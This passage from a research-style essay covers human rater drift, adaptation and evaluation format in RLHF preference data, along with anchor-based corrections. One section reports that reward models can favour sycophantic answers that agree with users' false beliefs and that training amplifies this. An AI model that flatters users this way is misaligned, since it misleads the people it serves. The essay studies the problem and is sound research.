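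A shift that affects all items equally also does little harm to comparisons between groups of items. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of antithesis, a rhetorical device, in research papers. One annotator called 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The items came in random order, so the drift should have raised the rate for every group of papers, and it affects comparisons between the groups less than the rates themselves. Each annotator's items also included 80 hidden repeats. This annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, but a rise of 4.4 points would change only three or four labels in 80, so there are too few repeats to confirm the drift.

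### When losses weigh more than gains

The cancellation depends on ratings rising in a straight line with quality. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain choices under risk, gives a reason to doubt this. People feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and each further step away from the reference point matters a little less. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give Tversky and Kahneman's formula for the value of an outcome, which for a letter of quality q becomes:

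v = (q − ρ)^0.88 if q is at or above ρ

v = −2.25 × (ρ − q)^0.88 if q is below ρ

The numbers 0.88 and 2.25 are medians from experiments with gambles for money, so applying them to letters is only an illustration.

Suppose two letters have quality 5 and 4. At a reference point of 3, both count as gains, worth 1.84 and 1, and the rater picks the better letter with probability σ(0.84), or 0.70. At a reference point of 6, both count as losses, worth −2.25 and −4.14, and the probability rises to σ(1.89), or 0.87. The rater is more likely to pick the better letter in both cases because v always increases with quality. But the reward model learns a gap more than twice as large in the second case, even though the letters are the same.

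On this account, raters whose standards have risen should find choices easier, so rising standards are a poor explanation for the growing share of near-ties among the Llama 2 raters. This suggests that the answers in each pair had become more alike.

A shift in the rater's reference point can also reverse which response wins more often overall, even if it only changes how strong each preference is. Suppose a warm letter is slightly better than a curt one on casual prompts (quality 6 against 5) and slightly worse on serious prompts (3 against 4), and both kinds of prompt are equally common. At a reference point of 3, the warm letter wins 69% of the casual comparisons and 27% of the serious ones, or 48% overall. At a reference point of 6, it wins 90% and 14%, or 52% overall. The rater still favours the same letter on each kind of prompt, but a reward model that cannot tell the two kinds apart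 would go from slightly penalising warmth to slightly rewarding it.

### When only one quality fades

Hedonic adaptation affects comparisons more directly, because it lowers the value of one answer but not the other. Suppose a rater values a warm answer at 1.5 when warmth is new to her and a plainer but more helpful answer at 1. She picks the warm one with probability σ(0.5), or 62% of the time. After months of warm answers, she values the warm one at 0.6 and the helpful one still at 1, so she picks the warm one with probability σ(−0.4), or 40% of the time. These numbers are invented, and in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth's advantage shrank but did not disappear.

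Loss aversion could have the opposite effect if people apply it to each quality separately. Consider a helpful answer with a helpfulness of 6 and a warmth of 4, and a warm answer with the reverse. A rater who is used to warm answers judges helpfulness against 4 and warmth against 6. For her, the warm answer has a value of 0, while the helpful one brings a gain of 1.84 and a loss of 4.14, for a total of −2.30, so she picks the warm answer 91% of the time. A rater who is used to helpful answers picks the helpful one just as often. People may therefore tire of warmth and still miss it when it is gone, and having them compare two answers cancels neither effect.

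A training set usually mixes judgements from people at different stages of adaptation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write this as an average over rater states. If r_s(A) is the score that a rater in state s gives answer A, the reward model sees

P(A preferred to B) = average over s of σ(r_s(A) − r_s(B))

Suppose 90% of the labels in the warmth example come from fresh raters and 10% from habituated ones. The warm answer then wins 60% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.622 + 0.1 × 0.401), which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to an advantage of ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. The reward model has only one score for each answer, so it applies this advantage to everyone, although the actual value is 0.5 for fresh raters and −0.4 for habituated ones.

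The sign flips once habituated raters supply more than about 55% of the labels, so the result depends on the developer's hiring as well as on people's tastes. A project that keeps recruiting new raters will get most of its labels from people who have not yet adapted, while the people who use its assistant every day do adapt.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a different state, the strain of working with distressing material. They predict that the longer raters are exposed to such material, the more they will prefer answers that validate the user's feelings unconditionally. Testing this requires a developer's own records. Labels that stayed stable over time, after accounting for the topic, the model version and the instructions, would count against the hypothesis. An analyst could use the same records to test for habituation by counting the warm answers each rater had already read instead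 of the distressing prompts.

They propose an audit of finished models that outsiders could run. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five answers to each prompt from every model. The auditor then measures features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much validation it offers for each piece of advice. The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model. It would test whether these measures work, but it could not show that raters' states had caused any difference between the stages. They have not yet measured the effect in any reward model.

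### Side by side and one at a time

The answers in a pair also influence each other. Suppose the other letter on the screen contributes a share k to the reference point for each letter, and the rater's usual standard ρ contributes the rest. The difference between her ratings becomes

b(1 + k)(q_A − q_B)

The rater's usual standard still cancels out of the comparison, and contrast within the pair only widens the gap between the two letters. With b at 1 and k at 0.3, contrast raises the share of comparisons won by a letter that is one point better from 73% to 79%.

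Seeing two options together can also change which qualities people notice, and this can reverse which option they prefer. Hsee (1998) asked people to judge sets of dinnerware. When people saw only one set, they judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When they saw both sets together, they preferred the larger one. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many such reversals between joint evaluation, in which people see the options together, and separate evaluation, in which they see one at a time. They explain the reversals with the evaluability hypothesis, which Hsee (1996) introduced in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*. People who judge an option alone rely on what is easy to assess, like a broken plate, even if something else matters more. The number of pieces is harder to assess, because people can't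 easily tell whether 24 is a lot until they see a set with 31.

Raters can judge some qualities of an AI answer on its own, but may notice others only by comparison. A rater who reads one AI-written letter can easily tell that it is warm, but may not notice that it lacks a deadline until she sees another letter that has one.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the format matters for AI answers. Human annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7, and annotators also compared the same answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. In 500 pairs, the two methods disagreed about 59% of the time:

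| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: answer 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: answer 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement involves ties. Reversals make up 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which both methods picked a winner. Part of this is ordinary disagreement between people, since a fourth annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others only about 63% of the time, even with half credit when just one side said "equal". The study therefore gives an upper limit on how much the format changed people's judgments. Reversals were more common between answers of similar quality, where a small change in what people notice can change which answer they prefer.

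However, comparisons may exaggerate minor differences. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used four openly available language models as judges. They took the answer that a judge had rejected and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge reversed its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers, and in only 9% when it scored them separately. When two answers were equally good and differed only in such features, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time but called a tie in at most 7% of comparisons.

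These judges were AI models, which do not get used to an assistant over several weeks, so the figures may not apply to people. If people react similarly, though, a developer who switches from ratings to comparisons to avoid a shifting standard will make the reward model more sensitive to style, where adaptation distorts the labels.

### Who compared what, and when

A reward model also has to rank answers that nobody compared directly. Suppose fresh raters in January compare the warm answer with a plain one worth 0, and the warm answer wins 82% of the time. In June, habituated raters compare the helpful answer with the same plain one, and the helpful answer wins 73% of the time. Scores of 1.5 for the warm answer, 1 for the helpful one and 0 for the plain one fit both sets of results exactly. These scores imply that the warm answer would beat the helpful one 62% of the time, though June's raters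 would pick the warm answer only 40% of the time. If the developer had collected the two sets of comparisons in the opposite months, the warm answer would have scored 0.6 and the helpful one 1, so the model would have ranked the helpful answer higher.

Checking how well the scores fit would not expose this, because they fit perfectly. In other cases, no set of scores can match all the recorded preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley–Terry training then finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the actual preference probabilities, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. If raters' tastes have changed, the month with the most labels therefore has the most influence, whether or not its raters resemble the people who will use the assistant.

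Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model scores one answer at a time, so each score is implicitly a comparison with the answers in the training data and can change when those answers change. They propose a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts which one people would choose. Its predictions depend much less on where the answers came from, which would help when a developer's pool of answers improves from month to month. It would not undo adaptation, because a preference model trained on ratings from the mix of fresh and habituated raters would still learn that 60% of people choose the warm answer.

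### How training turns a majority into a habit

In idealised RLHF, an advantage of Δ in reward multiplies an answer's odds by e^(Δ/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model writes warm and helpful answers equally often, and warmth has its learned advantage of 0.41, then with λ at 1 the policy writes warm answers 60% of the time, as often as the raters chose them. With λ at 0.1, it writes them 98% of the time, so a 60–40 split among raters becomes a 98–2 split in the assistant's answers. The habituated raters would have chosen the helpful answer 60% of the time, but they almost never get it.

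Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens in general. Let g be 1 if an answer has some feature and 0 if it does not. They prove that training changes the share of answers with that feature by

Cov(g, e^(r/λ)) / Z

where r is the reward, Z is the average of e^(r/λ), and both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. The feature spreads if it tends to occur in answers with a high e^(r/λ). When training is gentle, the change is approximately

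p(1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it) / λ

where p is the feature's original share. With p at 0.5, a gap of 0.41 and λ at 1, this gives about 0.10, which matches the rise from 50% to 60%. If only 2% of the starting model's answers are warm, the same gap adds less than one percentage point. Under strong training, a few answers with extremely high rewards can matter more than the average.

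The gap in average reward comes from comparisons between an answer with the feature and one without it. When the Bradley–Terry formula fits the preferences, the gap's direction depends on the average log-odds in those comparisons, so answers with the feature can win most of them and still have a lower average reward. For example, if warm answers win 55% of the time in nine tenths of the comparisons and 5% of the time in the rest, the average log-odds is −0.11. Curvature can therefore affect the gap even when it reverses no individual preference, because it changes the sizes of the log-odds being averaged.

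Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

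None of this involved raters who change over time. But the mathematics assumes only a gap in reward, so it also applies when that gap reflects how recently the raters joined.

They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from raising the share of such answers above the starting model's. They have not tested the correction in training. Adapting it to drift would be difficult, because the developer would have to know which feature the raters had tired of and decide how much of it users should get. Less agreement with false beliefs is clearly better, but there is no particular reason to think the starting model's level of warmth is right.

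### Why held-out labels miss it

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of training, by counting how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this test cannot expose a bias if the same group of raters labelled both the training and held-out comparisons. In the warmth example, a reward model that favours the warm answer matches 60% of the held-out labels, which is the best possible result. One that favours the helpful answer matches 40% and looks worse, although habituated users would prefer its choice.

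Bansal and colleagues found a similar problem when labels were collected the same way in training and testing. They used labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo to train one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the comparison-trained model improved it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained model by 5.0.

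Raters may not notice when a recorded label no longer matches their view. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested something close to this with 50 online crowd workers. Each worker read 20 pairs of AI answers, picked the better one in each, and explained some of the choices on the next page. Four times per worker, that page showed the rejected answer, labeled as the one the worker had selected. Psychologists call a failure to notice such a swap choice blindness. The workers failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Many defended the answer they had just rejected, including one who praised the accuracy of a reply that described Lucifer as a planet.

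Some workers noticed more than they reported, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, including in a questionnaire at the end. Failing to notice a swap is also different from drifting, because the workers might have made the same choices again the next day. But the experiment does undermine the safeguard of showing raters their old labels and asking whether they still agree, since many would probably say yes and give reasons.

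Other evidence suggests that one person's labels vary a good deal. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same annotator gave on pairs of similar prompts. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of AI answers, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs. In PluriHarms, another dataset, the share was about a third. Some of these differences could be deliberate, since the prompts were not identical.

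Wu also measured how much unstable labels harm a reward model by training models of two sizes on about 161,000 human comparisons, with a random share of the labels reversed. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but it disagreed with the version trained on the original labels about which answer was better in 11% of pairs. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

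The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why accuracy changes so little. If an answer should win 73% of comparisons, reversing a random tenth of the labels lowers its win rate to about 68%. Its score advantage shrinks from 1 to 0.78, but it still has the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

The damage from wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed what both reward models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This matters for drift because a modest change in taste will mainly reverse close pairs. But Wu reversed all of the closest 30%, a much harsher change than gradual adaptation is likely to cause.

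When half the labels were reversed, they contained no information, and using the reward model to choose among 64 answers was no better than choosing at random. The reward model's scores for the chosen answers still rose as the number of answers to choose from increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

Wu reversed these labels artificially and at random, so the experiment does not measure the effect of drifting raters. Random reversals shrink every advantage towards zero, whereas adaptation shifts the scores of one kind of answer in one direction. In the warmth example, the 10% of labels from habituated raters lower the warm answer's advantage from 0.50 to 0.41. The warm answer still scores higher, so accuracy on that pair would not reveal the change.

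Replacing people with AI judges wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. An AI judge with fixed weights won't start rating warm openings lower after seeing many of them, but training on human labels may have led it to rate them highly in the first place. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that a bias could pass this way from one model to the next without further human input.

### A training method with its own reference point

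KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), a training method introduced by Ethayarajh and colleagues, also draws on prospect theory. It learns from single answers marked good or bad, such as those with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. KTO includes a reference point, but it is unrelated to the rater's, so it doesn't correct for drifting standards.

Let r be the logarithm of how much more probable the current policy makes an answer than the starting model did. KTO gives each answer a value:

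σ(β(r − z)) if the answer is marked good

σ(β(z − r)) if it is marked bad

Training raises these values, so it makes good answers more probable and bad ones less probable. β controls how quickly the value levels off, and z is the reference point. To estimate z, KTO takes a small batch of training examples, matches each prompt with an answer to a different prompt, and averages r over these mismatched pairs, replacing a negative average with 0. This estimate roughly measures how far the policy as a whole has moved from the starting model.

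z depends on the policy's own probabilities, not on who marked an answer or when. If the rater clicks thumbs-up on the boiler letter in January and thumbs-down in June, and both labels are in the same batch, KTO uses the same z for both, and one label pushes the letter's probability up while the other pushes it down. Ethayarajh and colleagues remark that a person's reference point would give too much weight to outputs she had recently judged, but z doesn't record which outputs those were.

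KTO's reference point also improves performance. Removing it lowered scores by 3.6 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and by 4.0 points on school mathematics problems. With the reference point, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.

Training on thumbs can even make drift worse, because a thumb is an absolute judgement. A rater who clicks thumbs-up on anything above her current standard will approve a letter of quality 4 in January, when her standard is 3, and reject a letter of quality 5 in June, when it is 5.5. KTO would then make the weaker letter more probable and the better one less probable. This problem does not arise if the developer creates the labels from comparisons by marking each winner as good and each loser as bad, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did in many of their experiments. The rater applies the same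 standard to both items in a comparison, so it cancels out.

KTO tends to follow the majority when labels conflict. If most raters prefer A to B and a minority prefers B, a KTO update makes A more likely relative to B, provided good and bad labels carry equal weight. In the worst case, direct preference optimisation can produce a policy that writes B more often. KTO also learns little from examples that strongly contradict what the policy already does, which limits the effect of careless clicks. But if the minority are the 10% of raters who have read enough warm answers to tire of them, KTO will tend to discount the labels that show their preferences have changed.

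## Using fixed reference items to detect and correct drift

Suppose an assistant's new letters earn an average rating of 5.0 in January and 5.0 again in June. The letters may be no better than before, or they may have improved while the raters became stricter by the same amount. If a rating is the letter's quality plus a shift that all raters share that month, then

change in average rating = change in quality + change in the shift

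The developer knows only the left side, which is 0 here. That could mean that nothing changed, or that a gain of 0.8 in quality was offset by a shift of −0.8. Collecting more ratings of new letters does not help. Koren used old films to help resolve the same ambiguity, and a developer can get similar evidence by asking raters to judge some old letters again.

### Separating better letters from stricter raters

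An anchor item is a fixed output that raters judge at different times. Its text does not change, so if its average rating changes by more than chance allows, the raters have changed. Suppose the anchors' average falls from 4.0 in January to 3.2 in June, while new letters average 5.0 in both months. The shift is −0.8, so June's letters would have averaged 5.8 in January, which means the letters have improved by 0.8.

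This correction adds the same number to every rating, which is right only if raters have become equally strict about good and bad letters. Two anchors of different quality can test that. Suppose a weak anchor falls from 2.0 to 1.6 and a good one from 5.0 to 4.0. The straight line through both is

June rating = 0.8 × January rating

June's raters are using a scale that is a fifth shorter, so the new letters' 5.0 corresponds to 5.0 / 0.8, or 6.25, and the gain is 1.25. If the developer had averaged the two falls and added 0.7 to every score, he would have got 5.7.

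The 6.25 is an extrapolation, because the better anchor scored only 5.0 in January. The data don't show how June's raters score letters above that level, and those raters might be especially reluctant to use the top of the scale. Random error also grows outside the range of the anchors. If each anchor's June average has a standard error of 0.1, the 6.25 has a standard error of about 0.18, twice that of a letter midway between the two anchors. A developer who expects the assistant to improve should therefore include some excellent anchors from the start, such as letters written by an expert.

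He also needs enough ratings of the anchors to estimate the shift precisely. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, he needs 200 anchor ratings in each month for a standard error of 0.1.

Tests of anchors with people paid to rate AI outputs are hard to find, so the evidence comes from studies of exam markers, listeners, survey respondents, and AI models that act as judges.

### Old exam answers in new batches

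Testing companies handle rater drift with a routine called trend scoring. When they reuse a question that requires a written answer, they have the new markers score some of the old answers too.

Liao, Wang and Cao (2019) measured how marking shifted on a licensing test for new educators in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*. The test has 80 multiple-choice questions and seven written ones, which count for 30% of the total. When the testing company ETS reused two versions of the test, it mixed written answers from about 500 earlier candidates per version with the new answers, and the new markers scored them all in the same way. The earlier candidates' average total fell from 85.2 to 84.3 out of 114 on one version and rose from 81.2 to 82.0 out of 113 on the other. Their multiple-choice scores did not change, so the differences came entirely from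 the marking of the written answers. The new markers were not necessarily the people who had marked those answers the first time, so these shifts can include changes of staff as well as any drift in individuals.

Both shifts are less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but Liao and colleagues treat an error of half a point as large for this test. The shifts also varied along the scale. The new markers were stricter with answers of average quality on the first version and more lenient with weak answers on the second, by over 1.5 points at the bottom of the scale. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* uses the difference between two rater groups' average scores to set the size of a drift adjustment, but a single adjustment would have fitted neither version well.

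Liao and colleagues instead matched scores by percentile. If a tenth of the earlier candidates scored below 72 with the old markers and a tenth scored below 73 with the new ones, a 73 from the new markers counts as a 72 from the old ones. This method can handle a curved relationship between old and new scores, but it needs hundreds of old answers.

They also tested two ways to save money. Relying on the multiple-choice questions alone gave an overall error of 0.86 points on one version and 0.73 on the other, hardly better than ignoring the shift (0.91 and 0.75). By analogy, a developer probably cannot replace anchor letters with automatic tests of, say, factual accuracy, because the two measure different things. Using one marker instead of two to rescore the old answers worked much better, with errors between 0.27 and 0.41.

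Drift among exam markers can stay small for years. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes how the company's own staff compared markers' scores with expert scores on benchmark answers from 2016 to 2018. Mathematics marking was fairly stable, short English answers received slightly stricter marks over time, and essay marks became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on a student was less than one point on scales that span 432 to 582 points. However, exam markers work from detailed scoring guides, so they have much less freedom than a rater who decides which of two letters is more helpful.

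The choice of anchors can make raters appear to drift. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an example in which every answer has an even chance of a 1 or a 2 at the second marking, whatever it got at the first. If 90 of 100 rescored answers had originally earned a 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and the markers seem stricter. If 80 had earned a 1, it rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and they seem more lenient. With 50 of each, the average stays at 1.5 and the markers seem not to have changed.

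A developer who picks the letters with the highest January ratings as anchors will make this mistake, because some of those ratings were high by chance and will fall in June even without drift. Donoghue and Sgammato avoid it by using answers that two people marked on the first occasion. They take all the answers that got, say, a 2 from the first marker, and compare their later scores with the second marker's original scores. In simulations, only this kind of analysis detected drift reliably. For the letters, the developer could collect two ratings of each candidate anchor in January, choose anchors by the first rating and use the second as the baseline.

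### Hidden references in listening tests

Audio engineers put reference items into every trial of a MUSHRA test (short for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor"). In each trial, a listener hears several versions of a recording about ten seconds long and scores each from 0 to 100. The ITU's international standard, *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), requires these versions to include an unlabelled copy of the original and two muffled copies, one limited to frequencies below 3.5 kHz and the other to those below 7 kHz. Organisers discard the scores of anyone who rates the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the recordings, or who rates the 7 kHz copy above 90 that often. The standard also notes that most inexperienced listeners become more sensitive to flaws after frequent exposure, which is a form of rater drift.

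In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) used the MUSHRA test on synthetic speech in Hindi and Tamil, with 492 listeners. One of their results suggests that references keep a rating scale stable. When they added a fourth, better system to the Hindi test, the average scores of the three older systems moved by less than 2 points out of 100, although the human recording's score dropped by 8.

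A reference can bias ratings once new systems overtake it. In the standard test, where listeners compare each voice with a labelled copy of the human recording, the best Tamil system scored 71 and the hidden human recording 85. Yet in blind comparisons, listeners slightly preferred the system to the human. Varadhan and colleagues suspect that listeners in the standard test were scoring how closely each voice matched the labelled recording, instead of how natural it sounded. When they removed the labelled copy, the gap shrank from 14 points to 2 in Tamil and from 17 to 8 in Hindi. The rule of discarding listeners who give the hidden recording low scores makes the bias worse, because it can exclude people who honestly prefer the synthetic voice. As Varadhan and colleagues applied the rule more strictly, the systems' scores fell, though their ranking stayed the same.

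This problem could arise if a developer labels an expert's letter as the model answer and the assistant writes better letters in a different style.

The low-quality items can also mislead. The recording muffled at 3.5 kHz should sound mediocre, but Hindi listeners scored it 71, above all three synthetic voices, because it kept the rhythm and intonation of human speech. For Tamil, Varadhan and colleagues used deliberately damaged synthetic speech, which scored 20. They conclude that high-scoring anchors lower other systems' scores, while low-scoring anchors have no effect. The evidence for this is limited because it comes from two languages with different listeners and different top-scoring systems. The ITU standard warns that anchors can affect results and recommends making them resemble the systems under test.

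Machine translation researchers usually hide control items, such as damaged translations and repeats, among the sentences that crowd workers rate. These catch careless workers, who fail to score the damaged version lower than the original. They are less useful for detecting drift, because a worker who has become a point stricter will lower both scores and still pass.

### Vignettes in surveys

Surveys have a similar problem when people rate their own lives, because two people may mean different things by "good". King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed a solution in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Respondents use the same scale to rate themselves and several fictional people described in short vignettes. In one vignette, a woman without clean drinking water supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem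 and seems likely to win. Respondents rate how much influence she and they each have over the government. Everyone reads the same description, so differences in how they rate her reveal differences in how they use the scale.

The correction can work well. In a comparison of eyesight, people in Slovakia did better on an eye chart than people in China but rated their own sight lower. After correction with vignettes, the self-ratings agreed with the eye chart results.

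The method depends on two assumptions, which also apply to anchor letters. Vignette equivalence means that everyone sees the fictional person at the same level. Response consistency means that people use the same scale for the vignettes as for themselves. *Slipping anchor* (2011) tested both assumptions on older people in England who rated their mental and physical functioning, and rejected both. One of its tests, which is simple enough to borrow, checks whether groups of respondents differ systematically in how far apart they think two vignettes are. If they do, the vignettes don't mean the same thing to everyone.

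Equivalence fails if someone rating letters has tired of the warmth in an anchor letter, and consistency fails if she recognises the anchor and treats it differently from new letters. Survey researchers have used vignettes mostly to compare groups and much less often to follow the same people over time, so there is little evidence on how well these assumptions hold from month to month.

### Comparing every output with a fixed baseline

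A developer can also have June's raters compare new letters directly with old ones, since a general rise in standards cancels out in comparisons. This requires no ratings from January. If the new letters win 73% of the time, they are 1 point ahead by the June raters' taste.

Two popular benchmarks for language models, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, each compare every model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model and rank the models by how often they win. The judge is usually another AI model, which does not adapt as people do, so studies of these benchmarks show which baselines are informative but not how well a baseline corrects human drift.

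Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as the baseline on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree about every pair, to compare each baseline's ranking with one based on comparisons between all pairs of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. The worst baseline was the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, and the next worst was one of the weakest. Across five judges, the choice of baseline changed agreement with human votes by 0.18 to 0.31, at least as much as the choice of judge did.

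Extreme baselines do badly because almost every model gets the same result against them. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so those comparisons don't show which of the others is better. A developer using o3 as the baseline would need about 1,370 prompts, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has, to detect that one model beats another on 55% of the prompts where their results differ.

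A fixed baseline therefore wears out as an assistant improves. The Bradley–Terry formula shows how quickly:

| Lead over the baseline | Share of comparisons won | Comparisons per model to detect 1 more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | about 35 |
| 4 | 98.2% | about 760 |

"Detect" here means that the difference between the two models' win rates is twice its standard error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise updating the baseline to keep it close to the models under test, but a baseline that keeps changing is no longer a fixed reference.

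A developer can avoid this problem by linking baselines. Before the old baseline becomes too weak, he has raters compare it with its replacement. If the replacement is 2 points ahead of the old baseline and the new letters are 1.5 points ahead of the replacement, the letters are 3.5 points ahead of the old baseline. Each link adds some error. If he replaces the baseline every month and each link has an independent standard error of 0.1, the combined standard error after a year is about 0.35. A bias of 0.1 in the same direction at every link would add up to 1.2. Liao and colleagues similarly warn that a series of small shifts in one direction could substantially change an exam's effective pass mark.

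Linking through a single opponent also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this on AlpacaEval in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three similar models violated transitivity on about 8% of prompts, compared with 4% when the models differed clearly in quality. The violations largely averaged out over many prompts, but the ranking of 20 models still depended on which model was the baseline.

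Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results gave a better ranking than the fixed baseline, raising the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers, from 0.821 to 0.863. Adding a model to a list of 20 this way takes 19 matchups. Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that keeps matching the new model with opponents of similar strength, which takes only five matchups and gives nearly the same ranking.

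Comparing the old and new letters with the same reference items does not remove the effect of changes in raters' taste, so the same raters should make both sets of comparisons in the same month.

### How anchors can fail

A rater who recognises an anchor may repeat her earlier score, which would hide her drift. Wu's experiment suggests that raters remember their choices poorly, but a letter that comes back every week is easier to remember. A large pool of anchors, each shown only rarely to any one rater, reduces the risk. A rater may also recognise old letters by their style and mark them down because they seem dated.

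Anchors also have to appear among ordinary new letters, as the old exam answers did. Suppose new letters have improved by 0.8 since January and the rater's reference point has risen with them, so that an anchor that earned a 4.0 now earns a 3.2. If she rates the anchors in a separate session, her reference point moves back towards them. With α at 0.3 in Helson's formula, she gives the fifth anchor about a 3.8, and most of the drift has disappeared from the data.

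The anchors can also change how she rates the new letters. If a tenth of the letters in a session are anchors 2 points worse than the rest, her reference point is on average 0.2 lower and all her ratings are 0.2 higher. The correction still works in this case, because her ratings of the anchors and the new letters rise by the same amount, but her raw ratings are no longer comparable with those from sessions without anchors.

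Range–frequency theory predicts that an extreme anchor will cause a different problem by pushing the rater's scores for ordinary letters closer together. If the letters in a session range in quality from 4 to 7, the gap between a 5 and a 6 is a third of the range. Adding one terrible anchor of quality 1 widens the range, so the same gap is only a sixth of it.

The most serious failure occurs when only one quality has lost its appeal. Suppose ratings of warm letters have fallen by 0.8 points since January, while ratings of curt ones haven't changed. If all the anchors are curt, their ratings stay at 4.0, and the developer wrongly concludes that his new warm letters are worse. If all the anchors are warm, their ratings fall to 3.2, and he adds 0.8 to the rating of every new letter, including curt ones that needed no correction.

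Matched anchors can reveal drift that affects one style more than another. Suppose curt anchors fall from 4.0 to 3.8, while warm anchors that earned the same rating in January fall to 3.0. Both groups have lost 0.2, and the warm anchors have lost a further 0.8. The developer can treat the 0.2 as a change in raters' standards or their use of the scale, and add it back. But the 0.8 may mean that raters really do enjoy warmth less, as the assistant's users may too, and adding it back would remove that change from the reward model's training data.

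He can match anchors only on qualities he has thought of. A more general check is to plot each anchor's June rating against its January rating. If the raters have only become stricter or compressed the scale, the points should lie close to a line. If they have learned that a letter to a landlord needs a deadline, the anchors without a deadline will fall below the line. Liao and colleagues similarly plotted each question's difficulty for the old and new candidates, and found no outliers. With letters, the check would take dozens of anchors and many ratings of each, because chance also moves points off the line.

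### Instructing raters instead

A developer could also try to prevent drift by telling raters how to judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that clear instructions can change people's choices. Participants watched a vehicle take two paths through a simple delivery game and chose the better one. The researchers wanted some participants to judge by the points the vehicle collected, and others by how close its decisions were to the best possible ones. A path can collect many points through bad decisions, so the two rules sometimes favour different paths.

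Showing the relevant number beside each path moved choices significantly towards the intended rule, with about 40 people per group. Teaching people to calculate the number also moved choices significantly towards the rule, with ten people per group. When other participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged paths in a different game, only the points rule carried over. The researchers suspect that learning the more complicated rule tired people out.

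Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards the points rule, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly shifted people towards the decision-making rule instead. Developers therefore have to test a new wording before relying on it.

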